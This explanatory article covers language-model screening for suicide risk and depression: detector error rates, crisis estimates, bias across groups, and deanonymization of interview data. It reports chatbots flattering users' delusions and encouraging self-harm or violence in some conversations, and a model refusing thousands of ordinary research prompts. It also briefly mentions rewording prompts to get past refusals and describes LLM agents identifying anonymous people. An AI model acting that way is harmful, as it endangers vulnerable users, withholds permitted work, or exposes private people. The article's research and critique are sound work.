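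Rewording the prompt until the model complies is risky. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, found that common tricks for getting past refusals could drastically change a model's labels. If researchers change the prompt, they need to validate it again on all kinds of text. Alternatively, they can keep the original prompt, have people code the texts the model refused, and report how many there were.

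### The strain on human coders

Those refused texts are often among the most upsetting to read. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that suicide-related content online can distress people who see it, especially when it is graphic or describes a method. Coders have to read such material closely. Aquilina and colleagues put a content warning on their study, limited each participant to about 30 posts, and asked afterwards whether any post had distressed them or made them uncomfortable. Few of the other studies described here report asking their coders this.

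Sorting texts with a model first reduces the amount people have to read, but it doesn't spare them many of the most distressing texts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers describe suicidal thoughts, and a model flags 300 answers, including 150 of the 200. People check all 300, plus a random 500 of the rest to look for missed cases. They read 92% fewer answers, but the number they read that describe suicidal thoughts falls by less than a quarter, from 200 to about 153. Such answers now make up almost one in five of those they read, compared with one in 50 before.

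The saving is larger when researchers only need an overall percentage, because they can correct the model's labels with a random sample of 500 answers, about 10 of which would describe suicidal thoughts. If they have to review every flagged person, they can mix the flagged answers with ordinary ones, share them among more coders and keep the sessions short. Mixing the answers also keeps coders from assuming that every answer is severe.

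## What happens when a model searches for the few people at risk?

When a company scans its users' conversations for signs of suicidal intent, almost none of the people it checks are at risk. Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can therefore raise more false alarms than correct flags.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 people, which adds 9,985 false alarms. The positive predictive value (PPV), or share of correct flags, is therefore 1,350 out of 11,335, or 12%. For any true rate p:

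PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Changing the detector gives these results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | People found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 100% | 99% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

Finding every person at risk hardly changes the PPV, because false alarms still outnumber correct flags by more than six to one. The PPV depends much more on specificity and on how common signs of risk are in the setting. On a crisis line where 20% of users showed such signs, the detector in the top row would be right about 96% of the people it flagged.

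Developers can also run two detectors in a row. The second checks only the people the first flagged, 12% of whom are at risk, compared with 0.15% of everyone screened. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it keeps 1,215 correct flags and 999 false alarms. This raises the PPV to 55%, but the system misses another 135 people at risk. The gain will be smaller if the second detector tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

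*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind. It searches for chatbot replies that could put a user at psychological risk, not for users in a particular state. People who checked the flagged replies agreed with 97% of the two-stage system's flags, compared with 88% for a language model alone. These figures don't measure how many risky replies each system missed. With the first stage, the language model had to process about 97% fewer replies.

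### Working back from flags to the true rate

In the example, the detector flags 1.13% of users. A company that reported this as the rate of suicidal planning would overstate the true rate more than sevenfold. If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the figure. The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

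p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, the true rate of 0.15%.

When the condition is rare, a small error in the specificity greatly changes the corrected estimate. If the company believed that the specificity was 98.9% instead of 99.0%, the formula would give 0.04%, and with 99.1% it would give 0.26%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to review about 38,000 users who are not at risk. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because only one in about 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case. A random sample of 500 users, which was large enough to correct the survey estimate of distress, would usually contain one person at risk or none.

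### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis?

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represented about 1.2 million and just under 600,000 people, as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reported. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

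In September 2026, NPR still based its estimate of more than a million users a week on these data. By then, OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the same 0.15%, that would be at least 1.5 million people, but the share may have changed.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But in the announcement, OpenAI didn't give its detectors' sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for errors.

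If 0.15% were the uncorrected flag rate, the true rate could be quite different depending on the detector's accuracy. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would produce that flag rate if the true rate were about 0.06%. One with 50% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would produce it if the true rate were about 0.28%. Among 800 million users, these rates correspond to about 440,000 and 2.2 million people.

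False alarms are also more common per person than per message, because each person sends many messages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. If its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. A specificity of 99.99% per message then becomes about 99% per person over that week, which is the specificity at which most flags were wrong in the first example.

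### Checking the flags in real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates of a detector in actual use. The detector, a language model, checked conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. It read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians who couldn't see its answers then reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six cases. The model had flagged all six in at least three of its four readings, but it had also flagged five of the other 594. Its specificity was 99.2% and its PPV was 55% (6 out of 11).

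With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%, and the PPV from about 23% to 83%. The base rate in this app was 1%, while OpenAI estimates 0.15% for ChatGPT users. At that lower rate, the same detector would have a PPV of only 15%.

The company also changed its procedure because of false alarms. In a larger audit, the researchers first sent clinicians every conversation that the model had flagged at least once in four readings, unless the app's own safety classifier had already caught it. The clinicians confirmed 45 of 276 (16%), but they could not sustain that much reviewing, so the researchers required three flags out of four for the next batch. The clinicians then confirmed 35 of 68 (51%).

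The audit also tested whether Ash offered help. In three of the 80 confirmed cases, all involving self-injury, the user received no crisis resources. That is a failure rate of 3.8%. Stamatis and colleagues report 0.38% because they divide by all 800 conversations that the model had flagged, including false alarms. They also found no failures in the 600 random conversations, and conclude that such failures affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. But Ash needed to offer help in only six of the 600, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 46% among people who need help.

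One user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The safety classifier failed to flag later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognized it and offered crisis resources. A fixed set of test sentences would probably not include such a case.

Moore and colleagues tried to limit false alarms in their study of delusional spirals, long exchanges in which chatbots often encouraged users' false beliefs. Their model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched each code. Most codes required a score of at least 7 for a message to be flagged, but suicidal and violent thoughts required at least 9. Even so, when the researchers checked the flags by hand, they confirmed only 85% of those for suicidal thoughts and 62% of those for violent thoughts. Without this check, the study would have reported 17% more suicidal messages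 and 62% more violent ones.

The 69 confirmed suicidal messages make up about 0.02% of the 391,562 in the logs, or perhaps 0.04% of those that users wrote. OpenAI's estimate for all of ChatGPT is higher, at 0.05% of messages, even though everyone in Moore and colleagues' study had reported psychological harm. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI's figure includes implicit signs, while Moore and colleagues counted only explicit statements and set a strict threshold. They recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions from language models, and checking the labels manually.

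### Rating how serious the risk is

Crisis services need to know which users mention suicide and which are in the most danger. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, using the chat histories of 100 girls and young women who had contacted the German crisis service krisenchat. Four of the service's suicide prevention counsellors rated each history on a scale of 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness, a suicide plan or a recent loss. Five factors count triple, and the total, which does not estimate the probability of suicide, places a person at low, moderate, high or very high risk.

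An older open model, Mixtral-8x7B, rated the same factors from the five passages that a search tool judged most relevant to each. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt at three temperatures and repeated every rating 30 times. These are the results for the "very high" level at a temperature of 0:

| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 6% | 100% |
| Instructions with examples | 31% | 92% |
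| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 89% |

With instructions only, the model gave the same answer about the top level on every run, yet it missed 94% of the people whom the counsellors had placed there. It also rated about half of all the people above the lowest level as low risk. With examples in the prompt, it rated only 8% of them as low risk, so most of the people it missed at the top level still received a rating of moderate or high.

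In one explanation, the model wrote that a user had confirmed a suicide plan and then concluded that there was no explicit suicidal ideation. The counsellors sometimes disagreed with each other too, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.91 for low risk but only 0.63 for high risk and 0.76 for very high risk.

Thomas and colleagues sampled equal numbers of people from each risk level, but a service would normally see a very different mix. The prompt with examples has a PPV of 56% when a quarter of people are at very high risk, but its PPV would be 7% if only 2% were. Newer models may do much better than Mixtral. The researchers cite earlier work in which GPT-4 predicted suicide plans with a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 62%, compared with 70% and 53% for clinicians.

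### Depression scores from conversations with a chatbot

A company can also estimate every user's depression continuously, without a questionnaire. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), who all work for Slingshot and hold shares in it, did this for Ash in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. They used 3,953 people who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation, and trained the open model Qwen 3.5 27B to predict each person's total from their first week of messages.

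Few of these users had low scores. To balance the training data, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate scores for people who hadn't completed the questionnaire, and kept 521 with estimates below 10. They then added 1,892 users with scores estimated by their own model.

In the November 2026 version, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.67 for 422 held-out users, with an average error of 4.0 points. In an earlier abstract, Tieleman and colleagues reported a higher correlation (0.80) and a smaller average error (2.6 points) for 842 test users.

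At the usual threshold of 10, the model had a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 64% and a PPV of 91%. However, flagging everybody would have given a PPV of 80%, because 80% of the test users were above the threshold. If only 10% of users were above it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 22%. The model also had trouble recognizing people with few symptoms, and placed 10 of the 29 users with minimal depression at moderate or worse.

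Some of those 10 may have been more depressed than their questionnaires indicated. Tieleman and colleagues had another language model compare conversations with questionnaire answers, and it found contradictions in 10% of all cases and a third of those with minimal scores. The first model rated only 51 of 127 severely depressed users as severe, and another 56 as moderately severe. The researchers say it isn't ready to be used to flag people who are getting worse. Its average error is close to five points on the PHQ-9, which is a clinically meaningful change.

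A search of conversations can miss many people who report thoughts of suicide or self-harm on a questionnaire. Of the Ash users who filled in the PHQ-9, 61% reported at least some thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. In the audit of the same app, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 1% of conversations. The figures are not directly comparable, because the questionnaire item covers two weeks and includes passive wishes, while the audit counted single conversations from a different group of users. Still, the size of the gap suggests that many people with such thoughts don't mention them in most conversations. Most people with such thoughts also didn't mention them in the essays that GPT-4 scored.

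### When is it right to act on a flag?

The answer depends on what the company does next. Let B be the benefit of acting when a person really is at risk, and H the harm of acting when the person isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average if:

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × H

The first example's PPV of 12% means 7.4 false alarms for every correct flag, so B must be more than 7.4 times H. Showing a helpline number easily meets this condition, because a person who doesn't need it loses only a moment. A phone call to a relative may embarrass the user or expose a private matter. A police visit is hard to justify at a PPV of 12%, because it could frighten a household and leave an official record, and may not help even somebody who is suicidal. None of these studies followed people after a false alarm, so any value for H is largely a guess.

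The strongest reason to act is that a missed case can end in death, and the chatbot's own reply can't be relied on to prevent it. In Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56% of suicidal messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10%. They discouraged violence after 17% of violent messages and encouraged it after a third. Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, and newer models may respond better.

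However, false alarms affect many more people, and each one adds a sensitive guess about someone's health to their account. People who expect a call to their family may also stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. They would then lose a place to talk, and the detector would no longer have the text it depends on.

Human review before any drastic step reduces the harm of false alarms, but it takes a lot of work. If a detector flagged 1.13% of a billion weekly users and each review took five minutes, the company would need about 24,000 full-time reviewers. At a specificity of 99.9%, the company would need about 4,900.

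OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature covers far fewer people, because users must choose a contact in advance. When the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI aims to complete its human review of the case within an hour. The message to the contact gives only the general reason for the concern and includes no part of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the user is experiencing. This design limits the harm of a false alarm, but the feature can't help people who never set it up, and NPR notes that setup may be difficult for someone in crisis.

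Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's and receive similar alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested the alerts in 2026 with more than a dozen new linked accounts. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), a member of the team describes a tester who wrote about needing "a plan to end it" during a 30-minute chat. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts.

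OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after the accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The institute answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. A system that waits for repeated signs would send fewer false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who mentions a plan for the first time. The testers' conversations all warranted an alert, so they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a system that reacted sooner would send parents.

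## Does it work equally well for every group?

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over everyone tested, so a model can do well overall and still fail older people or speakers of a particular dialect. Researchers use "bias" to mean several faults, and each needs its own test.

### Three faults and their tests

A model can be less accurate for one group than for another. If its scores correlate with the PHQ-9 at 0.70 among women but only 0.40 among men, they are a poor guide to which men are depressed. To find such gaps, researchers calculate the correlation, or the sensitivity and specificity, separately for each group.

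Scores can also be too high or too low in one group for the same severity. Suppose a model ranks men as well as it ranks women but gives every man three points too few. A constant offset like this doesn't lower the correlation, but a regression can detect it:

model's score = a + b × PHQ-9 score + c × group

If "group" is 1 for men and 0 for women, c is the shift, here −3.

A label can change when only the writer's stated identity changes. To test for this, researchers add "I'm a man" or "I'm a woman" to the same post and check whether the label changes more often than it does between repeated runs on an unchanged post. This identity-swap test needs no questionnaire or human labels. However, a model can pass it and still work badly for men if men describe depression in words that the model doesn't associate with it.

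### Facebook posts by Black and White users

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) compared 434 Black and 434 White Facebook users in the United States who filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their posts. The researchers matched the two groups on age and gender (76% were women) and had similar amounts of text from each, with a median of about 12,600 words per Black user and 14,300 per White user.

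White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not rise with depression. Across the whole sample, 23 topics of negative emotion were associated with depression. Five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, were associated with it only in White participants. For the other 18, the association did not differ significantly between the groups.

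The researchers then trained separate regression models on each group's posts and tested both on held-out people from each group. The correlations with the PHQ-9 were:

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With 434 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.47 for the top left figure and from 0.04 to 0.22 for the top right, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on Black users' own posts did not help. Embeddings from BERT, an early language model, gave slightly lower correlations in all four comparisons.

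Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) objects that the result may reflect the setting. Facebook posts are public, and people who face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness may talk about depression only in private. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* also suggests that the setting matters. Adults with symptoms completed eight writing tasks, and the few features that went with depression differed from task to task.

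Rai and colleagues used methods that predate current language models, and few published studies have repeated the work with newer models on Black and White users' own posts. The closest evidence comes from interviews.

### Gender and ethnicity in the DAIC-WOZ interviews

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) compared two models on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a small model that others had adapted to mental-health text, and prompted GPT-4o-mini with a few labelled interviews as examples.

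They also tried two remedies while training Mental-RoBERTa. "Worst-group" training reduces the error of whichever group currently has the largest error. The other remedy adds a penalty for differences between groups:

total error = ordinary error + λ × largest difference in error between two groups

The table gives Mental-RoBERTa's sensitivity, with balanced accuracy in brackets:

| Training | Black | Hispanic | White |
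|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% (0.71) | 0% (0.50) | 71% (0.75) |
| Worst-group | 74% (0.72) | 88% (0.78) | 63% (0.65) |
| Penalty for differences | 98% (0.57) | 100% (0.58) | 98% (0.57) |

Worst-group training helped Black and Hispanic participants, but balanced accuracy for White participants fell by 0.10. The model trained with the penalty had almost equal sensitivity across groups because it flagged nearly everybody. Its specificity, calculated from the two figures in each cell, was only about 15%. Junias and colleagues measured fairness only by the gap in sensitivity, so this nearly useless detector had an almost perfect fairness score. A full comparison would also include false alarms.

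The Hispanic figures are based on only three people with depression. Detecting none of the three is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 71%, the figure for White participants. A study would need about 60 depressed people from the group to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points.

GPT-4o-mini's results differed considerably by ethnicity. With one example in the prompt, its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for Black participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. This fits De Freitas's view that Rai and colleagues' result depends on the setting, but only nine of the Black participants had depression. Changing the prompt or the number of examples did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups.

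GPT-4o-mini found 81% of depressed women and 74% of depressed men. When it flagged a woman, it was right 67% of the time, but when it flagged a man, it was right only 38% of the time. This is partly because fewer of the men were depressed (19%, compared with 27% of the women). A prompt that listed linguistic signs of depression narrowed the gap in detection rates from seven points to five, and adding an instruction to treat everyone equally narrowed it to three. The researchers describe the original gap as statistically significant, but their p-value is 0.07, so the improvement may be due to chance. Adding three examples to the plain prompt shrank the gap to two points, mainly because the model missed more depressed women.

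That list included frequent use of "I" and "me", which was not associated with depression among Rai and colleagues' Black participants. Using the list did no visible harm here, since balanced accuracy for Black participants stayed at 0.84.

### The same post with a different identity

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) added details of gender, ethnicity and age to otherwise identical texts and measured how much each model's F1 changed. They used two mental-health datasets, SAD and CAMS. SAD's creators built it to recognize everyday stress in text messages, although *HALF* describes it as a test of suicide risk detection. CAMS is about the causes of people's distress. On SAD, the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B changed by an average of 14.6 points from about 60%. Results on one dataset did not carry over to the other. On a fairness scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 on SAD but 0.10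 on CAMS.

Some of the differences came from refusals. Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 of the SAD prompts, and words such as "minor" and "teenager" could trigger a refusal. Changes in F1 can also understate the problem. If adding an identity to the prompts makes ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong labels correct, F1 may hardly change even though 20 people received a different label.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant" to the start of 654 Reddit posts expressing suicidal thoughts and 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. The sentences covered nine marginalized identities and four majority ones, such as White and straight. The study used "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher" as controls, because adding any sentence might change a model's reply.

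Six models replied to every version. The share of replies that recognized the suicide risk ranged from about 50% (Phi-4-mini) to 96–98% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Within each model, the share differed by less than two percentage points between marginalized and majority identities. These figures are averages over several identities, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. A yes-or-no measure would also miss a model that recognized the risk every time but rated it less serious for some writers.

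The explanations changed more. On the self-harm posts, Gemini attributed the writer's distress to a marginalized identity in 8.7% of replies and to a majority identity in 0.3%. For immigrants, the figure was 34%. One reply to a White writer mentioned "financial worries", while the reply to the same post from an immigrant mentioned "your immigration status" instead. Researchers who ask a model why respondents are distressed could therefore get causes that the respondents never gave. With guidelines written with a clinician's advice, these attributions fell to under 1% across the six models, but the replies also engaged less with people's identities in general.

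### Names and dialect

People usually reveal their background less directly, for example through their name or dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested the effects of both on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Changing a name had small effects. On average, the models called people with typically Black names aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often than people with typically White names.

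Dialect had a larger effect. Törnberg wrote 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with the same content. All 19 models labelled the African American Vernacular English versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine models. None of the tasks concerned depression, so the experiment can't show whether dialect would affect a depression score.

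Törnberg warns that the usual check against a small human-coded sample is unlikely to reveal such effects. If 5% of survey answers are in this dialect and researchers code 500 answers at random, about 25 will be in the dialect. Wrongly labelling an extra 15% of those 25 as "angry" would add about four errors and lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Researchers can find the problem by coding a larger share of the smaller group's answers and recording each answer's chance of selection.

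### Other languages and ages

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B underrated the severity of depression more often in Chinese than in English, despite similar accuracy in both languages. The models rated English social media posts and Chinese translations of them, with instructions in the same language as the post. GPT-4o chose the correct severity level, out of four, for 45% of the English versions and 43% of the Chinese ones. It rated 43 posts too low in Chinese but not in English, and 11 the other way round. For Qwen, the counts were 46 and 17.

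Overall accuracy did not reflect this shift because both models tended to overrate mild posts in either language. Lower ratings in Chinese reduced that error but made the models underrate more of the moderate and severe posts. A second translation method gave broadly similar results. Because the instructions and the posts changed language together, the study can't separate their effects.

Changing the language affects some models' ratings more than others. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) had two models rate from 0 to 100 how depressed a friend was, based on a message mentioning poor concentration and low energy. GPT-4o's average rating was 68 in English and 67 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3's was 63 in English, but in Chinese it answered 40 all 200 times. The experiment used only one message, and the prompt told the models to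 answer like people from China or the United States, so they may have been imitating cultural attitudes.

Models can work well on text people wrote in languages other than English. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.84 to 0.95, while the small model Ministral 8B never exceeded 0.51. These scores can't show which language is hardest, because the datasets differ in topic, labels and mix of posts.

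Raihan and colleagues also translated the posts into English and back, and report that scores fell by different amounts in different languages. But in their results with step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's scores fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Such uniform drops are surprising for languages as different as Thai and Spanish, so the translation results need an independent check.

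The evidence on age is thin. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, such as BERT and GPT-2, on short spoken answers in English, Spanish and Dutch, with PHQ-8 scores. It concluded that age affected performance more than gender did, but making the age groups equal in size changed the results significantly for only one of seven models. The balanced samples had 208 recordings, with 15% used for testing, which leaves about eight per age group in each of five runs. With so few, one more correct prediction would raise a group's accuracy in that run by 12 or 13 percentage points.

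They also report that models generally did best in English after they balanced the ages. Before that, six of the seven models did better in Spanish.

### When the questionnaire may be biased

Apart from the swap tests, all these comparisons depend on a reference standard. If a questionnaire works differently across groups, an accurate model can look biased, and a model that reproduces the questionnaire's faults can look fair. In Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, an outside researcher, Boyd, raises this objection to Rai and colleagues' study, saying there is growing evidence that depression questionnaires work less well for some people, such as Black men.

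Psychologists test for this with measurement invariance. They model the answer to each question as:

answer = intercept + loading × depression + error

A question's loading measures how strongly the answer depends on depression, and its intercept is the answer expected at a fixed reference level of depression. If the same values fit every group, equally depressed people should give similar answers whatever their group. For the PHQ-9, the same values have generally fitted different groups. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* found this for six ethnic groups in the Netherlands, in a sample of 23,182 people.

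Some studies, however, have found that PHQ-9 items work differently across groups. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found no problem in Peru but cites a Dutch study of primary care patients at high risk of depression, in which the sleep item had a higher loading for women and the loss-of-interest item had a higher loading for men. In *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024) studied 1,012 multiracial adults in the United States and found that the item on thoughts of death or self-harm worked differently across generations, with younger people more likely to report such thoughts.

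Rai and colleagues cite two American studies that found invariance across racial groups, and conclude that the PHQ-9 did not cause their result. The studies are good evidence for this but not proof, because the method compares the nine items with one another. If one group played down all its symptoms to a similar degree, its members would appear less depressed.

Random error in the questionnaire can't plausibly explain Rai and colleagues' gap either. Such error makes the observed correlation proportional to the square root of the scale's reliability. If the model tracked true depression equally well in both groups, and the PHQ-9's reliability was 0.84 for White participants, then lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.13 would require a reliability for Black participants of 0.84 × (0.13/0.39)². That is about 0.09, which would make their answers almost pure noise. A fault limited to Black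 men couldn't explain much of the gap either, since three-quarters of the participants were women.

Random error matters more when researchers check whether a model shifts scores for one group relative to another. With a reliability of ρ, the best estimate of a person's true score is ρ × observed score + (1 − ρ) × group average. If two people both score 10, but one is from a group that averages 5 and the other from a group that averages 10, a reliability of 0.84 gives expected true scores of 9.2 and 10.0. Even a model that recovered true scores perfectly would therefore appear to shift scores by 0.8 points between the groups.

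Researchers need a third measure with different weaknesses to tell whether the model or the questionnaire is wrong. Suppose a model scores older people, but not younger people, three points below their PHQ-9 totals. The model may be missing depression in older people, or physical illness may be raising their answers about sleep, appetite and tiredness. Clinicians could interview a sample from both age groups without seeing either score. If their ratings of the older people agree with only one of the two scores, the other is probably wrong.

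Clinicians may also have biases, such as seeing low mood as a normal part of old age. Researchers can check for this by giving clinicians copies of the same transcript that differ only in the stated age.

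## Can the people behind the text stay anonymous?

Someone who answers a survey about depression can lose privacy in three ways. The text may reach people and companies the writer didn't expect, such as a transcription service, the company that runs the language model, or other researchers who download the data. Somebody may work out who wrote it, or a model may infer something the writer never stated, such as a diagnosis. Each can happen without the others. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't share the text with outsiders, but the model may still infer suicidal thoughts that a patient had not disclosed.

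### Why removing names does little

Suppose a respondent in a country with 50 million adults writes:

"I'm a nurse up north and a twin, and it's been bad since I moved here from Portugal."

If one adult in 100 is a nurse, one in 20 lives in the north, one in 50 is a twin and one in 500 came from Portugal, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit is:

50,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/500 = 1

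The sentence contains no personal name. Software that also removed "Portugal" would leave about 500 candidates, but one or two more details from a longer answer could narrow them to one again. To name the nurse, someone would still need another source with the same details, such as a public profile or a news story, though a colleague might recognize the nurse without one.

Psychiatric histories are full of details that can identify a patient. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) point out that unusual life events identify patients even after software has masked names, and that these events are often part of the clinical picture. For example, a clinician may need to know that a patient's low mood began after a particular loss.

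### Six interviews with scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published 1,250 interviews in which its software had asked professionals how they use AI at work. It had removed some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. Using a language model with web search, Li linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li compared the interviews with the publications in detail but did not confirm the matches with the interviewees.

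Li rejected a seventh match because the project described was probably still under review. Once a paper on that project is published, the interview may become identifiable, so a dataset that is safe to release today may not be safe later.

Li and Anthropic disagree about what the participants had accepted. Anthropic told Li that the participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li objects that Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process and that participants could reasonably have expected anonymity. The script for interviews with a different group, the general workforce, included the statement that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which gives Li's view some support.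 Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset and seek consent again. By 8 January 2026, the company had only clarified the dataset's description.

A warning at the start of an interview may not be enough. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, Li notes that people reveal themselves gradually and may not realize how much they have shared. In several of the six interviews, follow-up questions, which interviewers also use to assess depression, drew out the details that made the project recognizable.

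### Identifying people at scale

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same threat on larger groups. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. A language model with web access then named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its recall (sensitivity) was 67% and its precision (positive predictive value) was 90%. On Anthropic's interviews, the model named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be correct.

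In another test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches it made were correct, their system found the right account for 45% of the profiles. A method that predates language models found 0.1%. When the system had only people's opinions about films, from different Reddit forums, it linked 2.8% of users at the same precision. It did better when more of the same films appeared in both sets of a user's posts. At 90% precision, it linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

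Everyone in these tests had a match for the system to find. In a real search, many people would not, and false matches would make up a larger share of the results, as false alarms do in a search for the few chatbot users at risk. Suppose a system correctly links 45% of the people who have a match and wrongly links 0.5% of everybody, with or without one. If everyone has a match, precision (the share of links that are correct) is 99%. If only one person in 100 has one, precision falls to 47%.

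An attacker can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system could still find 9% of the people with a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. The precision estimate is fragile because they tested only about 5,000 people without a match, and a single false match among them would have cut it to about 4%. They saw none, but that is compatible with a false-match rate of up to 0.06%, which would make precision only 1.5%.

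### What about people with little online presence?

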